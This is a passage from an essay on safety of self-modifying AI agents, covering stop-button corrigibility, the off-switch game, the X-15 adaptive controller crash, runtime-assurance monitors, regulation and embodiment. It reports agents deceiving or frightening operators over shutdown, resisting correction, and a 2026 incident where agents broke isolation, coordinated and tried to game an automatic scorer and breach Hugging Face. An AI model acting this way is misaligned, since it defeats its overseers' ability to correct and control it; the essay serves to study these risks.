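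Of the three agents, only the realistic one reliably keeps the goal it started with, and the main problem is that it does so even when that goal is wrong. If the designers made a mistake in u and try to correct it, the agent will rate the correction as a loss and resist it. It may even switch off its own learning if learning would change u.

### The stop button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether designers could build an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They call such an agent corrigible, and they study the simplest case, an agent with a stop button. Its utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build new agents only if those obey the button too. Apart from meeting these requirements, it should do its ordinary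 job. The condition on new agents connects the problem to self-modification, because an agent that replaces parts of itself could leave the button out.

Soares and colleagues prove that giving an agent a reward for shutting down if somebody presses the button, and its normal score if nobody does, goes wrong if the reward is too low or too high. In the following example, the normal score is 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can give up 1 point to hide a fault, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to alarm its operators, which raises the chance to 90%.

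| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Hide the fault | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 11.1 | **27.9** |

If the agent gets no reward for shutting down, it does best by deceiving its operators so that it can keep working. If the reward is 30 points, it does best by frightening them into pressing the shutdown button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do real harm to frighten them. At 10 points, shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving or frightening its operators.

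Self-modification can easily upset that balance. Suppose the agent improves itself so that the same job is now worth 20 points, while the reward for shutting down stays at 10. Working normally then yields 15 points, and hiding the fault yields 18.1. Utility indifference is meant to prevent this by always giving the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it may also have no reason to keep the button working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, that the agent should want the button to go on existing and working even when it can modify itself.

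Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception. An agent that still gains from misleading people would search for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover, and they think it unwise to run that search even if it is likely to fail. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their conditions.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that got access to its own off-button would press it, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown. The drawback, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an agent without access to the button has a reason to provoke people into pressing it. Goldstein argues that this risk is less serious than it looks.

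### Deferring to someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that is unsure what people want. The agent is considering an action whose value to a person is U. She knows U, but the agent knows only the probabilities of its possible values. The agent tries to maximize the value to her, and it has three options. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off.

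Suppose the coding agent plans to delete a folder of old files. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the deletion is worth +10 to the user, because it frees space, and 0.4 that it is worth −20, because she still needs the files.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person lets the agent proceed only when deletion would help her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible. The agent then keeps its off switch because her decision whether to use it provides information about what would help her, so the agent needs no extra reward for shutting down.

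The incentive shrinks if the person makes mistakes or the agent becomes confident. Suppose she decides correctly 80% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, still the best choice. If she is right less than about 57% of the time, the agent does better to switch itself off. Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that deletion is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 8.5, while waiting for the same 80%-reliable person is worth only 7.4, so the agent bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but find the same pattern. They see this as reasonable in some cases. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

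For an agent that keeps learning, the incentive to defer may therefore weaken as it grows more certain, rightly or wrongly. Designers could keep it artificially unsure, but that makes it less useful. The game also assumes that the agent can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a person who almost never makes mistakes can leave a robot unsure which goal she has, when the same action would be best under two different goals.

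Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a more basic objection to the proof that an agent does better by deferring. (CIRL is a family of models in which an AI system learns a person's goals by working with her.) The proof assumes that the agent has the right model of what people value, with only some details left to learn. Programmers make errors, and an error in that model can remove the agent's incentive to obey.

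In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the system calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and whatever it has learned about θ. The system is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the person then loses 50, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does.

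Adding a shutdown option that the system is free to ignore doesn't help, because a faulty system still expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers instead force the system to shut down on command, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which raises her average result to 0.9. But when Carey gives the system a way to avoid situations where the shutdown command works, the faulty version takes it and the losses return. Utility indifference doesn't reliably solve this either, because a system that gains even slightly by using the button's parts for something else will do so.

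Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on a complete and correct model of human values. Robot engineers make the same choice when they use separate safety controllers. Engineers working with a self-modifying agent also have to make sure it can't edit the module or work around it.

### Does the agent have to be a coherent goal-seeker?

All these models describe an agent with a single, stable utility function. Omohundro gave a reason to expect one. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep travelling in a circle, paying for each trip and never ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors would exploit inconsistencies like this, so an agent able to examine itself would have reason to remove them in advance. According to the theorem he relies on, an agent that can't be exploited this way behaves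 as if it maximizes some expected utility.

Coherence alone does not imply that an agent will protect itself. Everitt and colleagues note that, at least when self-modification is ruled out, any way of behaving maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest value to behaving in exactly that way. A program that shuts down whenever someone asks therefore maximizes a utility function too. To have a reason to protect itself, an agent also needs a goal about the world that its survival would help achieve. A coding agent that receives a task, finishes it and stops may not have such a goal. Its "goal" is often a few sentences in its instructions, and the next user supplies different ones.

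Critics made similar objections less formally. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) disputed the idea that a chess computer would treat every obstacle to winning as a threat. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a program asked only to produce plans would often find that the best plan was to turn the program into an agent. One commenter answered that a program told to do one finite thing and then stop would be disobeying if it created agents to carry on. Another complained that the warnings about self-modification only described what "may" happen, and asked for numbers.

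Defenders can reply that Omohundro only described tendencies that designers have to counteract, and that people keep giving agents longer and more open-ended jobs. They can also point out that an agent can do damage without having a lasting goal. A commenter on the same post imagined a machine with two modules for different types of problem. Asked to solve a problem of one type as cheaply as possible, it sells the other module, and its owner finds out when she needs that module the next day. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent likewise harms itself because it doesn't foresee what an edit will do, and the loss of teachability that Wang and colleagues describe doesn't require hostility either.

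The objection therefore mainly weakens the claim that agents will generally resist correction. Whether they do depends on the goals that training and instructions give them, and the theorems can't settle that. The objection hardly affects the claim that self-modification makes test results out of date, because even a confused agent without any stable goal can overwrite the script that engineers tested.

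### How fast and how far

Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion would "clearly" occur, but the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better that machine will be or how long the work will take. If each round of redesign improves an agent by 10%, its ability doubles about every seven rounds. If the first round improves it by 10% and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, the agent never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Good's argument is compatible with both outcomes, and with rounds that take longer each time because the easy improvements have already been made.

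Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much more a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. He describes it as an open problem. Critics in the LessWrong discussion expected future systems to develop gradually from earlier ones that hadn't turned into agents. One compared the problem to building a bridge in an earthquake zone, where engineers choose the largest earthquake the bridge has to survive and add a margin. The reply was that someone still has to say how to do this for an AI system, and that rejecting each bad design as it comes up doesn't produce a good one.

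How quickly agents improve matters a great deal for whether they could outgrow human control, but much less for whether an earlier test still applies. In the robot cell, doubling one speed setting made the tested boundary unsafe, although the arm was no more intelligent. Slow change would still help, because it gives people time to respond. If an agent changed itself once a month, its developers could retest it after each change. A coding agent that saves a new script after every job could change dozens of times before anyone finished the first retest.

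## The view that the difference is one of degree and can be engineered

Engineers can avoid retesting a self-adjusting machine after every change by testing the rule that governs its changes, limiting how far those changes can go, and keeping a simple backup in case the rule fails. Aircraft engineers have worked this way since the late 1950s. On the second of the three views, self-modifying agents need more of this kind of engineering, but nothing fundamentally new.

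### A flight controller that tuned itself

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and within a few minutes it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. At high speed lower down, a small movement of the same surfaces turned the aircraft sharply. A controller with one fixed setting would tend to be too weak at the top of the flight or too strong at the bottom.

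The third of the three X-15s carried Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which adjusted its own settings in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot moved the stick to command a rate of rotation, which an electronic model converted into a smooth target. Gyroscopes measured the aircraft's actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the target and actual rates by a number called the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

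Suppose the pilot asked for 10 degrees per second in pitch. The model's target would be 6.3 after half a second and would then approach 10. If the aircraft had reached only 5.0 by then, the difference would be 1.3. With illustrative gains of 0.4 and 0.8, the controller would move the tail by a further 0.52 and 1.04 degrees respectively. In thin air the aircraft needed the larger movement.

The best gain was the highest one that did not make the aircraft shake, and the MH-96 found it by trial. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

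y = |F(δ)| − k

where δ (delta) is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. If y was positive, the controller lowered the gain, and if y was negative, it raised the gain.

The MH-96 flew 65 times. During re-entry, it damped unwanted motion better than the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s, although pilots rated the two types about equally in most other phases of flight. It also coped with some changes to the aircraft itself. The handling stayed the same when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. But after they removed a lower fin, simulations indicated that two functions they had added for the old shape now tended to destabilize the aircraft, and engineers had to take them out.

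Under the definitions used for agents, the MH-96 learned by a fixed rule. It changed three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, within upper and lower limits that engineers had set. It could not change the filter, the threshold k or those limits.

### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight with the MH-96. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after release, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to spark and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the aircraft drifted sideways. The main attitude instrument was in a rarely used mode, and Adams probably responded to it as if it were in the normal one. The X-15 went into a spin at close to five times the speed of sound.

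The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel, as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

NASA attributed this behaviour, which had briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights, to electronics that could carry only signals up to a certain size. A large command used up that range, so the small, fast oscillation no longer showed in the signal. F(δ) then fell towards zero, y became negative, and the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The surfaces began to swing violently, and once they reached their maximum speed the oscillation sustained itself.

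The controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the sparking started the accident, and that managers had not required environmental tests for the experiment because they did not regard it as critical to flight. They think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by ending the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the break-up to the oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off, as he was supposed to when he changed to manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures that affected one another and the pilot's decisions.

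To correct the fault in the rule, Dydek and colleagues later designed a controller that accounts for how far the surfaces can move. It calculates how much of the aircraft's error comes from a surface reaching its limit and adapts only to the rest. This let them prove that adaptation remains stable for the faults in their model. In a simulation where one tail surface lost 80% of its effect, the MH-96 lost control but the new controller recovered.

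They conclude that with such controllers every X-15 flight would have been safe. This goes beyond what they tested. The 80% loss was their guess at what the electrical fault did, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin. The proof also does not cover a pilot misreading an instrument.

Supporters of this view find the record as a whole encouraging. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the X-15 accident the only one in which a crew died on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. That count is reassuring only to the extent that people have flown on such vehicles often. NASA also returned to the idea. The adaptive control planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still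 a Platform for Knowledge*.

A machine that compensates well for faults can keep the person who is supposed to take over from noticing them. When electronic parts failed during the flights, the pilot generally did not notice, partly because the controller adjusted its gain to make up for the loss. Pilots also felt uneasy because the stick no longer gave them the usual cues about changes in speed.

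### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Adams had to remember to switch the MH-96 off, whereas runtime assurance does that kind of switching automatically. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control software has a backup based on the simpler, well-tried control laws of the 747.

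The system has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The monitor measures the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor works out the worst state the machine could reach before the next check if it takes that action.
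4. If the simple controller could still keep the machine inside its safety envelope from that state, the action goes ahead.
5. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

The takeover therefore has to happen well before the machine reaches the edge of the envelope. Consider a robot cart that drives towards a wall under the control of a program that keeps learning. The simple controller can only brake. The cart's distance from the wall is D, its speed is v, its greatest possible acceleration is a, its braking rate is b, and Δ is the time between checks. The learning program may stay in control only while

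D > vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/2b

The first two terms are the distance the cart could cover before the next check if it accelerated as hard as possible, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. At 1 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ten checks a second, the right-hand side is 0.41 m. With one check a second, it would be 2.5 m.

The condition does not include the learning program, so the program could rewrite itself completely and the cart would still stop before the wall. Nobody would have to retest the program. This is the strongest technical argument for the view. The separate safety controllers in an ordinary robot cell are based on a similar idea.

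The guarantee depends on the numbers. If the program found a way to get 3 m/s² out of the motor, the cart would need 0.54 m, and a takeover at 0.41 m would come too late. The brakes also have to work, the sensor has to report the right distance, and the program must have no access to the monitor. The electrical fault on the X-15 disturbed the controls and the instruments at the same time, and a monitor that relied on the same faulty data might not have helped.

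Runtime assurance needs a known operating envelope and a safe state to fall back on. Both are easy to specify for a cart, but for the coding agent they depend on what it can access.

| What the method needs | Cart | Coding agent in an isolated copy of the project | Coding agent with email and live servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state the monitor can measure | Distance and speed | The files in the copy | Files, messages, accounts and other people's computers |
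| A known envelope | Never touch the wall | Change nothing outside the copy | Nobody has a complete description |
| A safe fallback | Brake to a standstill | Delete the copy and start again | Stopping the agent leaves its earlier actions in place |

The method carries over quite well when the agent works in an isolated copy, often called a sandbox, provided the isolation holds. The difficulty comes when someone uses the agent's work outside the sandbox. A script that was harmless in the sandbox then runs on real data, and deleting the sandbox doesn't undo the script's effects.

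Outside the sandbox, even stopping can do harm. If the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping it midway may leave some records in neither. Engineers can often make such a job finish completely or not at all, but they have to do this for each type of job, and a general agent takes on jobs they did not plan for. They can also define the envelope as a list of permissions. A monitor can enforce that list reliably, but the list doesn't cover the effects of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to edit one folder may put a script there that another computer runs every night.

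### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Regulators can instead assess a planned change when they first assess the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finalized guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

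For example, a company might sell software that marks possible fractures on X-ray images. Its plan could allow the company to retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner. The plan would specify test images kept separate from the training images, and forbid releasing any version that misses more fractures than the current one. It would not cover adding a feature that looks for tumours. The FDA's guidance covers changes made automatically by software as well as those made by people, so the idea does not exclude self-modification. But the guidance recommends that the changes be specific and that the manufacturer be able to verify them.

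The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A "substantial modification" makes such a system legally new, so it needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the definition. (CERRE is a regulation research centre, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series.) A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

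For example, if the provider of a recruitment tool planned to retrain it each year on recent applications of the same kind, the retraining probably would not count as a substantial modification. If a customer added a feature that judges applicants from video recordings, that change probably would, and the customer would then take on the legal duties of a provider. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks also includes some that agents could make to themselves, such as adding external tools or revising their instructions in ways that give them new abilities.

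The rule gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly, because changes covered by the first assessment don't need reassessment later. If the description is too broad, the assessor approves changes without knowing much about them.

Approval in advance can also fail when several systems depend on one another. In CERRE's example, a hospital program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a second program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. An update covered by an approved plan makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives estimates unlike those it was tested with, and may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, a coding agent that improves one of its scripts can cause errors in other scripts that use its output.

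### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

European law on machinery deals with self-change more directly. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the Machinery Regulation, lists six categories of product that manufacturers must have an outside body assess. Four cover familiar dangerous equipment, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with built-in systems that behave this way.

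Both categories cover only systems that perform a safety function. If the box-stacking arm learned a better grip while a conventional laser scanner protected the workers, its learning would not put it in either category. A learned camera system that determined when the arm must stop could belong to one of them.

Whether it does depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is disputed. Suppose engineers train the camera's neural network to recognise people, freeze its weights and install it. On a narrow reading, the network is not self-evolving, because it will respond in the same way every day. On a wide reading it is, because it acquired its behaviour through training and no engineer wrote the rules it follows. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading. The law's purpose somewhat supports the wide one, because a frozen network can fail to detect a worker just as a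 changing network can. In the terms used for agents, a frozen network does not modify itself, and the wide reading is about how hard learned behaviour is to check.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary gives 14 January, but a later correction to the official text changed the date.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, has since moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its articles apply directly to those in Section B, and the law for that type of product has to supply the rest. The European Commission must therefore add new AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These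 requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Until then, outside bodies may be assessing self-evolving safety components without the new requirements, although manufacturers can already choose to follow standards written for the AI Act. The dispute over frozen models may also affect the new requirements, because they cover AI systems that count as high-risk under the Act, which for products generally depends on whether the law requires an outside assessment.

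The same amendment lists types of AI system that assessment bodies can apply to examine. The list includes "AI systems that learn from their environment" and a group of emerging technologies, among them "Agentic AI". European lawmakers thus treat agents as another type of product for specialists to assess, much as the second view recommends.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known general version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They expect AI to spread slowly through important work because organisations have to adapt to it, and because people demand more evidence of reliability where mistakes have serious consequences.

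They also argue that safety requires defences around the model and does not depend mainly on giving it the right goals, because whether an action is harmful often depends on circumstances the model cannot know. They point to methods that engineers already use in other fields, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification and giving each program only the permissions it needs. They argue that firms have a commercial reason to use such controls, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth deploying, and that regulation can strengthen this incentive.

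This answers part of the argument that self-modification is a difference in kind. An agent that might resist correction is much less dangerous if it has few permissions and a separate monitor. The essay does not claim that control will come automatically, and it recommends policies that make society more resilient when AI systems fail.

Its argument about time is weaker for agents that modify themselves. Slow adoption leaves time for testing if the product stays roughly the same after adoption. A company might spend two years deciding whether to trust a coding agent, and the agent might then rewrite its own tools within a week. Users can also introduce self-modification without a regulator or a cautious employer deciding to allow it, for example through the add-ons that let OpenClaw agents change their own configuration without asking.

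### Changes that nobody proposed

The weakest point of the engineering view is that most of these methods assume an accountable party proposes each change, or at least the rule that produces it, and can describe the change beforehand. For example, Honeywell's engineers wrote the rule for the gain and set its limits, and a device manufacturer writes its own change plan. The AI Act's rules on modification likewise concern changes that a provider or another party makes.

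When the coding agent writes its date converter, by contrast, no person proposed the script. The user asked for a working program, and the agent's developer has probably never heard of her. CERRE acknowledges a related gap in the law. If a company gives a general assistant new tools and connects it to internal systems, the assistant may start doing tasks that count as a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE says the rule that normally identifies the responsible party is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. A general assistant has often had no initial assessment, so there is nothing to compare its changes with.

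The law could close part of this gap by holding someone responsible, perhaps whoever gave the agent permission to write to its own files, much as an employer answers for the work of its staff. The candidates would include the developer of the model, the author of the scaffold, the author of an add-on, the company that uses the agent and the person who gave it the task. A clear choice would help injured people get compensation and give the responsible party a reason to limit permissions. But that party could still learn about a script only after it had corrupted a database, too late to have tested the script.

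Another possible answer is a broad change plan, which could let the agent keep any script that passes a fixed set of tests. The regulator would then approve this rule instead of each script. Engineers did something similar with the MH-96, but it would be much harder with an agent. The MH-96's rule controlled only three numbers within fixed limits, and it still failed because of a misleading signal. Test results can also mislead, since a script can pass the tests and do damage in a situation they do not cover. If the agent can edit the tests or the rule, the plan no longer describes the agent.

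A narrow plan avoids most of these problems. It could, for example, let the agent write scripts that convert dates from one format to another but cannot access the network or delete anything. A manufacturer could describe such scripts in advance, test a sample of them and accept responsibility for the rest. But the agent would have to ask a person before making any other lasting change, and it would lose much of the generality that made it useful.

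Requiring a person to approve each change would restore an accountable author, at least formally. The person would have to understand what she approves, but if an agent changes itself dozens of times a day, she may soon be approving scripts she has not read. Automatic checks could do some of this work, although they have mathematical limits.

The engineering methods therefore apply best when an agent's changes to itself resemble those of the MH-96. If a coding agent may adjust only how often it retries a failed command, between one and ten times, engineers can test the whole range and name the person who set it. If the agent may write and keep any program, they can still confine it and limit its permissions, but they cannot describe its next version in advance.

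## The view that having a body matters more

On the third view, whether a machine has a body matters more for safety than whether it rewrites its own program. A robot can injure people when it moves, but it is easier to confine because it is a physical object in a known place.

People who argue this way often treat two claims as one. The first is that intelligence depends on having a body, so software alone will not become general. The second is that a body determines what harm a system can do and how people can stop it. If the first claim were true, software would stay limited however much it modified itself, and engineers could concentrate on robots. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because a software agent could be as capable as any person and still be unable to crush someone against a conveyor.

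### Whether intelligence needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for the first claim in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He criticised AI programs that manipulated symbols, such as "box" and "banana", whose connection to real boxes and bananas existed only in the programmer's head. His "physical grounding hypothesis" was that an intelligent system has to get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals as physical action, rather than use typed input and output.

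Brooks's main argument came from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving around and reacting to a changing world are the hard part, and that reasoning and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can do both. He considered the opposite reading, that later progress was fast because symbols are so powerful, and answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own.

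The first layer of his robot Allen's program kept it away from obstacles and halted it if something was directly in front. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The halting reflex kept working unchanged beneath the wandering layer, rather like the separate safety controller in a robot cell.

The evolutionary argument shows that bodies came first in animals, but engineers do not have to follow the same order. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the environments had to be physical. It proposed operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and avoid many side problems of physical machinery. A coding agent works in that type of environment and constantly corrects itself using the results of its commands.

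Brooks has since conceded much of the point about language. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he writes that large language models had none of the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need, and that the new methods "undeniably worked much better" than earlier ones. The models may have got their grounding second-hand, from text written by people with bodies, but that would still mean the software itself can do without a body.

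Brooks now defends a narrower claim about hands. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record those signals and extract the useful parts. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one experiment he cites, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it, and four times as long after researchers anaesthetised her fingertips. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

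Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. One of his readers raised a good objection to his view. Machines mastered language without access to the things that words refer to, which sceptics had said was impossible, and enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way. The reader added that the internet contains a vast supply of text but nothing similar for dexterity, so the comparison leaves the question open.

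Others still hold something close to the original claim. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) takes Brooks's work to suggest that intelligence based only on symbols and text may remain fundamentally incomplete. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similar-sounding argument that does not require a body. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that machines should learn this from video and other sensor data, which could come from recordings.

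An accident in July 2026 shows some of what agents without bodies can now do. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at the company studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

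Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of the work to others. Agents recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own chances of success. They also built shared tools and found software flaws that its makers had not known about. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of these results, even if it had run for a very long time.

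The agents also made a mistake that a defender of embodiment could cite. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they did not use them because they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its code. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up. But people also act for days on beliefs they haven't tested, so having a body does not prevent this kind of mistake.

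The strong form of the first claim looks wrong, because software agents can carry out long, varied and cooperative projects without a body, at least when the work is on computers. The claim is much more plausible for manual skill. This makes the safety claim the more important of the two.

### What a body adds to the harm

A body makes some mistakes immediately dangerous. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI* and point out that attacks that only make a chatbot produce embarrassing text can injure people when the same model controls a machine. For example, an attacker could make a driverless car misread a stop sign by slightly changing its camera's input.

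The size of the body matters as well. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2³ = 8). Brooks uses this to explain why people feel safe near half-size humanoids and should not feel safe near full-size ones. At the same speed, a leg with eight times the mass carries eight times the energy. If the whole robot topples over, the fall releases 16 times as much energy, because its weight also falls from twice the height. For example, if the centre of mass is halfway up, a 10 kg robot 0.9 m tall releases about 44 joules when it falls, while an 80 kg robot 1.8 m tall releases about 706 joules. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

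None of this depends on self-modification. A humanoid with a completely fixed program can fall on someone.

A walking robot also has no simple way to stop. A wheeled robot that loses power usually comes to rest where it is, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly driving its motors, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall and injure someone. One reader of Brooks's essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that factories can fence such robots off like any other industrial robot, and that safety standards for humanoids are coming. Brooks was not persuaded that they would arrive soon. Even without the ability to modify themselves, humanoids that walk among people would make it harder to assume that a machine is in one place where people can stop it.

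### The arm and the coding agent compared

The box-stacking arm and the coding agent differ in five ways that affect how much harm they can do and how people can limit it.

| | Box-stacking arm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Moves at 1 m/s and places a box in a few seconds | Runs commands that take anything from a fraction of a second to hours, often in many copies at once |
| Copying | Someone has to build, ship and install another arm | Someone starts another copy, if there is enough computing power |
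| Location | Bolted to the floor of one cell | The model runs on known computers, but its actions can take effect on any system it can reach |
| Cost of a new ability | A new task program, perhaps a new gripper, and a new risk assessment | Often one script, which other copies can use as well |
| Means of stopping | A button or a scanner; the arm stands still 0.4 s later | End every copy, withdraw its access and remove what it left behind |

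The advantage over robots of the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have come less from the pace of each action than from working in large numbers without a break. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread over 48 hours, 17,000 events is about one every ten seconds, which is enough time for a robot arm to stack a box. If about 700 agents produced them, each agent accounted for only about 24. These figures are rough because the records are probably incomplete.

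The arm can hurt someone faster than the agents can. In the earlier example, the arm was running at twice its tested speed and hit a person about 0.36 s after the scanner detected him. No supervisor could have reacted in that time, which is why robot cells have automatic stops. The agents took hours, so a person could have intervened if they had been watching and had understood what was happening.

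Robots and general agents differ more clearly in how they can be copied. A factory cannot acquire 700 robot arms by accident. A robot's program is as easy to copy as any other software, so an update could still spread a harmful change to every arm of the same model. But each arm would remain in its own cell behind its own scanner. OpenAI, not the agents, started the copies in July, but the agents did copy one another's methods. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted instructions for repeating it, hundreds dropped their other work and joined in.

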